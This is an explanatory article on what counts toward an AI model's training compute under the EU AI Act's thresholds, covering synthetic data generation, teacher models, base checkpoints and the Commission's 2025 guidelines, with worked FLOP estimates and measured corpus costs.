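# What counts toward an AI model's training compute: synthetic data, teacher models and base checkpoints

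## Training compute and the work that precedes the final run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States use it to decide which models fall under their strictest rules, so a developer whose model passes a set number of operations takes on extra duties. The number depends on where the count starts. Suppose a company trains a large model, uses it to write the training material for a smaller one, and releases only the smaller one. The company could report only the small model's training, or add the operations used to write the material, or add the large model's training as well. Two equally capable models can therefore have very different reported figures.

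DistilBERT, an early example of the gap, is a compressed version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. If BERT's training took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT's total is 3 units counting only its own training, and at least 103 counting BERT's as well.

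Researchers still decide paper by paper which compute to count. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), a study of models that learn from other models, reports 16 to 37 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) for training the learners and excludes the separate stage of preparing the teachers. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a small reasoning model trained partly on text written by much larger models, including one more than 300 times its size, and its account of computing resources covers the chips that trained the small model. This is ordinary practice in research, but it becomes a problem when a legal duty depends on the number.

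### Operations, parameters and tokens

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion such operations a second. A week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

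A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, arranged so that they turn an input into an output. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running the model on some text to get an output is a forward pass. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain in a study for the European Commission's science service, and the two together come to about 6 operations. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens:

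- training a model: about 6 × N × D
- generating or scoring text with a model: about 2 × N × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a worked example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training took 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating 100 billion tokens of text with the same model would take 2 × 3.8 billion × 100 billion, or 7.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1% of the training compute. Scoring 100 billion tokens of text from another source would take the same compute, since the model has to process every token either way.

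Both formulas assume that the model uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N should be the number of active parameters. The formulas also leave out the compute used to relate tokens to one another across a long text, which is usually a small share of the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25. The simple estimate is about 6% below the detailed one.

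A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second. At half of peak speed, that gives about 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate for 23 models where both were possible, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For upstream work, the hardware method cannot separate one use of a chip from another, and it cannot count computation on chips that the developer does not control, such as those running another company's model behind a paid interface.

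*Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses the formula 6 × N × D to compare two ways of training a forecasting model, and finds that one reaches the same accuracy with 38% less compute. That method relies on statistics computed before training, while the data is being generated, and the formula doesn't include that work. The 38% therefore reflects only a reduction in training steps, and whether the method uses less compute overall depends on how much the preparation requires.

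### How a current model is made

Developers often start from a base checkpoint, a saved set of weights from earlier training, instead of from random numbers. For example, the Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B on the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to produce those weights.

Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, has usually used more compute than any other stage. According to Epoch AI, it made up 90 to 99% of all training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Vagueness about the remaining compute therefore did little harm at the time.

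A growing share of training text is synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model has written or rewritten. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a strong model generates a large pool of raw material from a small amount of real or seed data. The developer then filters the pool, and the share kept is called the retention rate. Generating the data involves only forward passes and does not change either model's weights. The new model's weights change only when it trains on the filtered data.

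Distillation is the special case in which the developer wants to transfer the generator's abilities to the new model. The generator is then called the teacher and the new model the student. The student can train on the teacher's text, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. How the two models divide the work affects the total compute. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) uses the term "off-policy distillation" for training the student on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

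Suppose a student model with 4 billion parameters is trained by on-policy distillation from a teacher with 100 billion. For each token, generating the text with the student takes 8 billion operations, scoring it with the teacher takes 200 billion, and training the student on it takes 24 billion. The teacher's scoring accounts for 86% of this total, which excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

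It is also unclear how much of a teacher's compute should count toward any one student. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), the teacher answered each set of prompts once, and the researchers reused the answers for students of several sizes and with several training settings. The formulas don't specify whether to count the teacher's full compute toward every student, split it among them, or count it only toward the first.

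After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The score may come from a simple check of the answer or from a reward model trained to score answers. A reward model is an auxiliary model, which developers use during training but do not release as part of the result. These later stages, called post-training, used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at about 1% of its pre-training compute, but they put post-training at roughly 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025.

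The amount of compute used to generate training data, relative to the amount used to train on it, varies widely. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues' figures, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so the program used about 500 times as much compute to generate its training data as to train on it. Tülu 405B is at the other extreme. One of its last training stages taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, using a frozen copy of the model for comparison. The model being trained used 6 operations per parameter per token, and the frozen copy used 2. For 150 million tokens, the total was about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model.

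The final run is the training that takes the released model from its starting weights to its finished ones, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Upstream compute is any other compute that contributed to the model, whether developers used it before the final run or separately from it.

| Step | Effect on the released model's weights | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the earlier model behind a base checkpoint | Supplies the starting weights | 6 × its parameters × its training tokens |
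| Pre-training | Changes them | 6 × the model's parameters × tokens |
| Writing synthetic data | Supplies data only | 2 × the generator's parameters × tokens written |
| Training a teacher | No direct effect | 6 × the teacher's parameters × its training tokens |
| Teacher writing or scoring text | Supplies data only | 2 × the teacher's parameters × tokens |
| Student learning from the teacher | Changes them | 6 × the student's parameters × tokens |
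| Fine-tuning | Changes them | 6 × the model's parameters × tokens |
| Reinforcement learning: attempting tasks | Supplies data only | 2 × the model's parameters × tokens |
| Reinforcement learning: scoring by a reward model | Supplies data only | 2 × the reward model's parameters × tokens |
| Reinforcement learning: updating | Changes them | 6 × the model's parameters × tokens |

### Why laws use compute thresholds

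Regulators care about what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Both are hard to measure, especially before the model exists. Compute is a crude substitute with practical advantages. Heim and Koessler note that it tends to rise with capability, that a developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training, and that outsiders such as cloud providers could check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main pre-training run begins that the model will pass a threshold. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would base decisions about safety measures on better evidence.

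A further reason, given by the European Commission, is that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure. In one of its examples, training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than for the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, which is six times larger but was trained on far less text.

The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The compute counted toward this second threshold includes some of the work before the final run. The US threshold of 10^26 first appeared in President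 Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force, and it also defines a "frontier model" in California's law SB 53. For a model that trains on 15 trillion tokens and uses all its parameters on each, the three thresholds correspond to about 1.1 billion, 110 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, which tens of models were about to pass. The Commission had not committed to doing so. *FLOP around and find out* points out that the thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 also rely on what developers themselves report.

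### The state of measurement standards

There was no standard method for measuring training compute when legislators chose a threshold of 10^25 and the White House chose 10^26. Heim and Koessler noted the gap in 2024 and recommended the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. Under its seven principles, developers should count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. They should leave out calculations that chips repeat only to save memory, and branches of training that they later discarded. They may use approximations that change the total by less than 5%. None of the principles covers synthetic data or teacher models. Under the closest one, if a developer joins several independently trained models and trains the result further, all of the computation counts.

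In 2025 Erben and colleagues still found no standardized method that worked across architectures and training methods. They proposed that developers estimate compute from both the formula and the hardware and take the mean of the two. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean and the annex uses the harmonic mean, but for two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice changes the result by little more than 1%. What to include is a larger source of uncertainty. They recommended leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data, while acknowledging that the AI Act's preamble lists it among the activities that count.

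The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 go further than the Forum's brief, because their annex addresses synthetic data, teacher models and inherited weights separately. The guidelines are not binding, and two engineers following them could reach different numbers. A provider may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, as long as it documents its assumptions. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, just under the threshold for systemic risk, when the true figure is as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

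## The European Union's general rule for cumulative compute

Three texts govern what counts toward the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the Act itself has the most legal force. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them if the "cumulative amount of computation" used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's articles do not define "cumulative".

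Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, partly fills the gap. According to the recital, cumulative compute includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before its release. The examples given are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data. A recital helps courts interpret an article but imposes no duty of its own. Recital 111 is also open-ended, so it doesn't settle whether training a reward model, for example, belongs in the total.

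The European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 are the most detailed of the three texts but have the least legal force. They do not bind providers (the companies that place models on the market), and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has written that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider may interpret "cumulative" differently but risks having to defend that interpretation to the Commission.

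### Two definitions of training compute

"Training compute" has two meanings in the guidelines. Under paragraph 118, for a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it covers only compute that directly contributes to updates of the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount. The Commission also applies the cumulative amount when assessing whether a model has systemic risk, so a provider does not need to know the model's class before calculating the number. A provider therefore uses the cumulative amount to test a model against 10^25 and the narrower one to test it against 10^23, the rough threshold for being general-purpose.

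Generating synthetic data updates no parameters, so the compute used for it doesn't count toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold, although it does count toward the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^22 to generate private training text for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^23, but the model stays below the lower threshold because only the 8 × 10^22 counts. If both steps used 100 times as much compute, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, all of which counts toward the systemic-risk threshold, so the model would exceed it.

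The narrower count probably does little harm at the lower threshold, because 10^23 FLOP is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of tasks competently. A small model that can do so because it was trained on a large volume of synthetic text could therefore still come under the Act. What is counted matters more at the 10^25 threshold, which creates a legal presumption.

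The narrow definition is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts at tasks are forward passes. These attempts could be considered a direct contribution to the updates, since there would be no updates without them, or they could be treated like synthetic data. The guidelines don't settle this for the 10^23 test. For the 10^25 test, the attempts count either way because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

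Two cross-references to these definitions in the July 2025 text are wrong. Paragraph 15 points to paragraph 115, which is about enforcement dates, and paragraph 28 points to paragraph 116, which is about future reviews. The definitions are in paragraphs 118 and 119.

### All compute that contributed

The general rule for cumulative compute, in paragraph 119, is that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The Commission chose a general rule because training methods vary too much, and change too quickly, for a complete list.

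The rule differs slightly from recital 111, which depends on what an activity was intended to do. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests. One could argue that the recital leaves this compute out because the aim is to restrict the model, but it counts under the guidelines because fine-tuning updates parameters. Now suppose a developer trains a model for a month, finds that it has become worse, and returns to the earlier weights. The recital would seem to include that month because the developer intended to enhance the model. The general rule appears to leave it out because nothing from that month survives in the released weights. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also leaves out discarded branches of training.

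Paragraph 122 lists compute that providers need not count, including compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train teacher and reward models. Three other exclusions are more general.

Compute used for purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), does not count as long as the work does nothing to improve the model. If the developer later trains on transcripts from red-teaming, the exercise has produced training data, and its forward passes would count under the general rule.

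Providers can also leave out compute that improved the model only through what people learned from it. The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. This exclusion fits less well when a program tests thousands of training settings and passes the best ones straight to the final run. Read literally, the guidelines would count the compute for those tests because no person learned anything from them, but would exclude it if an engineer had gained the same knowledge by reading the results. I doubt the Commission intended that.

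The last general exclusion is for recomputed activations. Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass, and the backward pass needs them. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and have the chips calculate them again. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, training takes about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The formula 6 × N × D already leaves out the repetition, but a provider estimating from chip usage has to subtract it, or the estimate could be a third too high.

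### From the April draft to the final text

The Commission reached this rule after a public consultation in the spring of 2025. In its working document *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose models, proposed deciding what to count based largely on when the work took place. It would have counted activities that were part of training or fed directly into it. It would have excluded other work before the large pre-training run, such as research, prototypes, small test runs and the tuning of training settings. It would also have excluded improvements made when a model is in use, such as software that lets it work with tools.

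A cutoff based on timing fits upstream compute poorly, because developers can generate synthetic data long before pre-training starts. The AI Office's April document still counted such data by treating it as feeding directly into training. In the final text, the date of an activity no longer matters. The two versions usually lead to the same count, since research and small test runs typically improve the final model only through what people learn from them. They can differ for the automated search described above, because the April document explicitly excluded the tuning of training settings.

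Other changes affect the thresholds and the provider's duties:

| Subject | Working document, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that indicates a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Accepted inaccuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |
| Estimate due before the large pre-training run | Pre-training compute | Cumulative training compute |
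| Major later changes by the same provider | Could create a distinct model | Remain part of the same model |

The Commission raised the first threshold because several of the models used to set the lower figure came from academic and non-profit groups, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

Under the final text, providers must include upstream compute in their advance estimates. The April approach based the first estimate on pre-training alone, because the AI Office reasoned that pre-training made up the vast majority of the total and that providers might not know the rest beforehand. For example, a provider might plan 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of private data generation and fine-tuning. Under the April approach, its first estimate would have been below the 10^25 threshold, and the duty to notify would have arisen later,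 when it became clear that the total would exceed the threshold. Under the final text, its first estimate is already above the threshold.

The last change in the table prevents a provider from restarting the count by calling a further-trained model a new one. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the large pre-training run as development of the same model, even after release, and tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's life. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it with another 2 × 10^24, the model crosses the threshold after release. Counting compute used after release is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which refers to activities before deployment, and the guidelines don't explain how to reconcile them.

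### Estimating and notifying

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies allocate compute before a large run begins, so the deadline can pass before training ends.

The notification should give the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a document platform described on the European Commission's policy page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

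Reporting compute to two significant figures suggests more precision than the Commission asks for. Paragraph 123 allows a 30% margin, so a reported 2.3 × 10^25 is compatible with a true figure from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

A provider could leave out some upstream compute and still stay within this margin. If private synthetic data accounts for a fifth of a model's true total and the provider omits it, the true total will be 25% higher than the reported estimate, which is within the margin. Using the margin to justify that omission would be a poor reading of paragraph 123. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete, and this difficulty doesn't justify omitting compute the provider knows about. The AI Office can also use the documentation that providers must keep to find such an omission.

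A provider above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. This could help a developer whose total is high because it generated data wastefully and whose model is unremarkable. The provider bears the burden of proving that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, for instance with benchmark results. It cannot cite its safeguards as an argument, since the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk. The provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers the case.

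If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The legal position in December 2026

In July 2025 the Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) expected formal adoption to follow once translations were ready. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now offers the official copy in all 24 official languages. The page has the original Communication approving the draft, but no separate act of adoption and no revised version. This matters little in practice because the Commission describes the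 guidelines as issued and uses them to guide enforcement, and adoption would not have made them binding.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the AI Act, didn't change the compute rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), its most important effect is to postpone obligations for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends nothing between Article 50 and Article 56, so the articles on systemic risk are unchanged. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 30 July, still sets the presumption at 10^25 and includes the two-week deadline.

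The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act under Article 51(3). Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, and either could extend that period by another three. The Commission does not appear to have adopted such an act by early December 2026, so the threshold is still 10^25.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. The AI Office still expects to work mainly through technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those are insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies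 obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of a Commission document. Providers and officials may therefore privately settle many questions about what counts toward training compute.

Under Article 53(5), the Commission could also adopt a delegated act that sets a binding method for measuring and calculating certain figures in providers' technical documentation, including training compute. Official European standards could provide another common method, but the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

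## Synthetic data generation

Synthetic data generation counts toward cumulative compute under recital 111. It can take less than 1% as much compute as the final training run or more than ten times as much, depending mostly on the size of the generating model and how much of its output the developer throws away.

### How developers generate training text

For pre-training, developers often have a model rewrite web pages, for instance as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Reading a token takes as much compute as writing one, so if the new version is as long as the original, reading the original doubles the compute.

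A larger generator doesn't necessarily write better training data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens to find out which choices matter. They trained small models on half rephrased and half original text and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. When the rephrased half consisted of pages rewritten as maths problems, the models scored 15.3 with a 1-billion-parameter generator and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one. Generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much chip time. A more elaborate prompt, which has the generator plan before it rewrites, worked somewhat better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion. For simple rephrasing, though, a developer can use several times as much compute on generation without improving the final model.

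Developers also have models write new text from a prompt or a short source passage. *It's All Training* (2026), by the company PleIAs and several European universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The team used each passage 100 times, varying the type of question, the difficulty, the language and the intended reader. When prompts are short, most of the compute goes into generating the text.

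When prompts are long, however, input tokens can far outnumber output tokens. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a study of code-completion models, sent about 2.5 million requests, each with roughly 4,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. The generators processed about 10 billion input tokens and generated 250 million, so an estimate based on output alone would miss about 98% of the tokens. The share of compute missed could be smaller if many requests began with the same text, because a generator can store its intermediate results for that text and reuse them.

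For maths and programming, developers often sample many answers to the same problem and keep the correct ones. Most of the compute then goes into discarded answers. If a model solves a problem once in 16 attempts and each attempt is 5,000 tokens long, it must generate 80,000 tokens to produce one training example. Checking can take almost no compute when a program compares the answer with a known result. Using a model to judge the answers adds a forward pass over each one.

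Rephrased text may also be heavily filtered. *Recycling the Web* (2025) built the REWIRE corpus by having Llama 3.3 70B reason about and rewrite every document in a large web collection, then scoring the results with a small classifier and keeping the top 10%.

### Generation compared with the final run

The formulas for forward passes and training give the ratio between generation compute and training compute. Let N_s be the number of parameters in the student (here, any model that trains on the data), D the number of tokens it trains on, and s the synthetic share of those tokens. Let N_g be the number of parameters in the generator and r the retention rate.

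- The final run takes 6 × N_s × D operations.
- The student trains on s × D synthetic tokens, so the generator has to write s × D / r.
- Writing them takes 2 × N_g × s × D / r operations.

Dividing generation by training gives:

**generation ÷ final run = (N_g ÷ N_s) × s ÷ (3 × r)**

The number of training tokens cancels out. The 3 is there because training on a token takes three times as many operations per parameter as generating it. For mixture-of-experts models, both parameter counts should include only active parameters.

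The formula assumes that the student trains on each synthetic token once. If it trains on the same text four times, the ratio falls to a quarter of the formula's value. The formula also counts only the tokens the generator writes. If the generator reads p tokens for each token it writes, the ratio is 1 + p times as large.

| Generator | Student | Synthetic share | Retention rate | Generation as a share of the final run |
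|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70 billion | 20% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 70 billion | 70 billion | 20% | 50% | 13% |
| 70 billion | 7 billion | 50% | 100% | 167% |
| 70 billion | 7 billion | 50% | 10% | 1,667% |

Generating synthetic data takes negligible compute when a small model rewrites a modest part of a large model's training data. It takes more compute than the final training run when the generator-to-student size ratio, multiplied by the synthetic share of the training data, is more than three times the fraction of generated output the developer keeps. If the generator and student are the same size and all the training data is synthetic, this happens when the developer keeps less than a third of the output.

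The retention rate alone can determine whether a model crosses the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Suppose a student with 100 billion parameters trains on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A 70-billion-parameter generator wrote 30% of the tokens, and the developer does not make the data public. If the developer kept half of what it generated, generation adds 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is 8.2 × 10^24. If it kept a tenth, generation adds 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold even though the final run is identical.

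### Measured costs

*It's All Training* gives an unusually complete account of the compute behind SYNTH, a synthetic corpus. The team collected the records of every SYNTH-related job on its NVIDIA H100 clusters. The jobs took 16,044 GPU-hours, including 10,804 for generation (development included) and 4,936 for training. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 GPU-hours.

The team trained four models on the corpus and assigned each a quarter of the compute used to generate it, or 1,536 GPU-hours. Pre-training the main model, which has about 600 million parameters, took 843 GPU-hours. Its share of the generation was therefore 1.8 times its pre-training compute, and generating the whole corpus took 7.3 times as much. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, trained for about 11 hours on 16 chips, so its share of the generation took almost nine times as much compute as its training.

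Other teams have disclosed less, but enough for a comparison. *It's All Training* gives the hours for SYNTH below, and Niklaus and colleagues, who built the FinePhrase corpus, give the rest. The last two columns cover only the writing of the text and are calculated from the generator's size and the number of tokens, assuming 12 billion parameters for all of SYNTH and about 13 billion active parameters for Mixtral.

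| Corpus | Generator | Tokens | H100 GPU-hours | FLOP for writing | Share of the chips' peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 3% |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 5.6 × 10^22 | 4% |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | 6.5 × 10^20 | under 2% |
| SYNTH | mainly Gemma 3 12B | 80 billion | 6,145 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 9% |

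REWIRE used 24 times as many GPU-hours as FinePhrase to generate fewer tokens, mainly because its generator is about 40 times larger. Even so, Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained on FinePhrase scored higher.

The last column matters when estimating generation compute from chip usage. Training the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model ran at about 30% of the chips' peak speed. Generation is usually much less efficient, because the model writes one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The percentages would be higher if they included reading, but they would probably still be far below training's. A provider that applied the 50% utilisation from the Commission's training example to REWIRE's GPU-hours would get 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 11 times the figure for writing.

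The SYNTH team didn't record utilisation for every job, so it assumed 20% and estimated about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the final corpus, more than twice the figure in the table. Processing prompts and generating text that the team later discarded could explain the difference, as could a utilisation below 20%. Second-hand figures are no more reliable. Niklaus and colleagues listed SYNTH at 4,000 GPU-hours several months before the team itself reported 6,145.

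Synthetic data that takes a lot of compute to generate can still account for a small part of the total if the model trains on it many times. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used generators with about 1 billion parameters to rewrite a limited supply of human text. Whenever the student model stopped improving, they retrained the generators to write what it had not yet learned. For a 400-million-parameter student, synthesis took 10.9 GPU-hours per 0.8 billion tokens of source text, while pre-training on the same number of tokens took 2.7. But because the student went through its data many times, pre-training took 162 GPU-hours over the whole project, compared with 33 for generating the text and 26 for training the generators. The data therefore accounted for 27% of the total. The share was 19% for a student with 1.1 billion parameters,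 because the generators stayed the same size.

### Private data and discarded samples

Under paragraph 120 of the guidelines, a provider must count the forward passes used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including passes for data that was discarded. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the 10.

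This is why the formula divides by the retention rate. A developer that filters as strictly as the REWIRE team has to count ten times the compute used to generate the text it keeps. Paragraph 120 doesn't mention the compute used to score samples, but the general rule would include it, since the selection improves the training data.

Training compute includes the compute used to generate samples that the developer later discards, but not the compute used in a failed experiment, because only people learned from the experiment. Suppose a developer generates 10 billion tokens with one prompt, finds them useless and deletes them. It then writes a better prompt, generates 100 billion tokens and keeps 50 billion. The developer counts the compute used to generate all 100 billion tokens, but not the first 10 billion.

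The line is harder to draw when software tries 20 prompts and automatically keeps the output of the best one. All 20 batches should probably count, because the developer is selecting from a pool, as with the Commission's 100 samples. Oddly, a batch counts in full if the developer keeps even one sample in a thousand, but can be treated as a failed experiment if it keeps none.

At least 4,659 of SYNTH's GPU-hours for generation went into work other than the final corpus. If the corpus were private, the provider would count 6,145 GPU-hours assuming all the other work was exploratory, or 10,804 (76% more) assuming all of it fed into the selection of the final text.

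### The exemption for public data

The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data. This makes sense for a developer that collects text from the web, because nobody can reliably tell which pages were generated by AI, which model was used, or how many drafts were discarded.

The reason for the exemption doesn't apply to a developer that generated the data itself and has the records, but the exemption is worded broadly enough to include it. PleIAs released SYNTH under a permissive licence, so none of the 6,145 GPU-hours spent on the corpus would count toward its models. If it had kept the corpus private, the total for the 600-million-parameter model would be about eight times as high in GPU-hours. Both totals are far below any threshold, but at the same ratio, a model trained on a private corpus would exceed 10^25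 FLOP once its final run used about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A developer close to the threshold could therefore lower its count by publishing its data, though this would give competitors something valuable. It might not have to publish everything, because paragraph 120 applies when the data that the model trains on is not public. Read literally, the paragraph lets a developer that publishes the 10 selected samples leave the other 90 out of its count as well, even though it never releases them.

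It is less certain that publishing the data after training excludes the compute used to generate it. The guidelines set no date by which the data must be accessible. If the data is still private when the provider makes its advance estimate, paragraph 120 applies and the duty to notify may arise at once. Publishing the data a year later doesn't undo a notification that was due. It is unsettled whether the provider could then recalculate and argue that its model no longer meets the threshold. The Commission would have good reason to refuse, because the provider always knew where the data came from and the model's capabilities haven't changed.

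The annex doesn't define "publicly accessible" either. A free download clearly qualifies, but a dataset that researchers must apply to get, or that anyone can buy from a company, might not.

### One corpus, several models

The SYNTH team divided the cost of its corpus equally among four models and noted that each share shrinks as more models train on the corpus. This is reasonable for a research budget but fits the guidelines poorly, because the whole corpus contributes to each model that trains on all of it. Under the general rule, a private corpus would count in full toward each of the four models.

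Counting the compute used to generate the data in full for each model is also more stable. If providers could divide that compute among models, a model might drop below the threshold because its provider later trained another one on the same data. The threshold applies to each model separately and nobody adds the totals together, so it is not a problem that full counting records the same operations several times.

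When a model trains on only part of a synthetic corpus, how that part was chosen should affect how much of the generation compute counts. The largest SYNTH model, for example, trained on about 50 billion of the corpus's nearly 80 billion tokens. If a provider picks such a portion at random, the remaining text didn't contribute to that model, so counting five-eighths of the generation compute seems right. If the provider picks the best 50 billion tokens, the rest was used in the selection, like the 90 discarded samples in the 100-samples example, so all of the generation compute counts. The guidelines don't address partial use, so this is an inference from that example.

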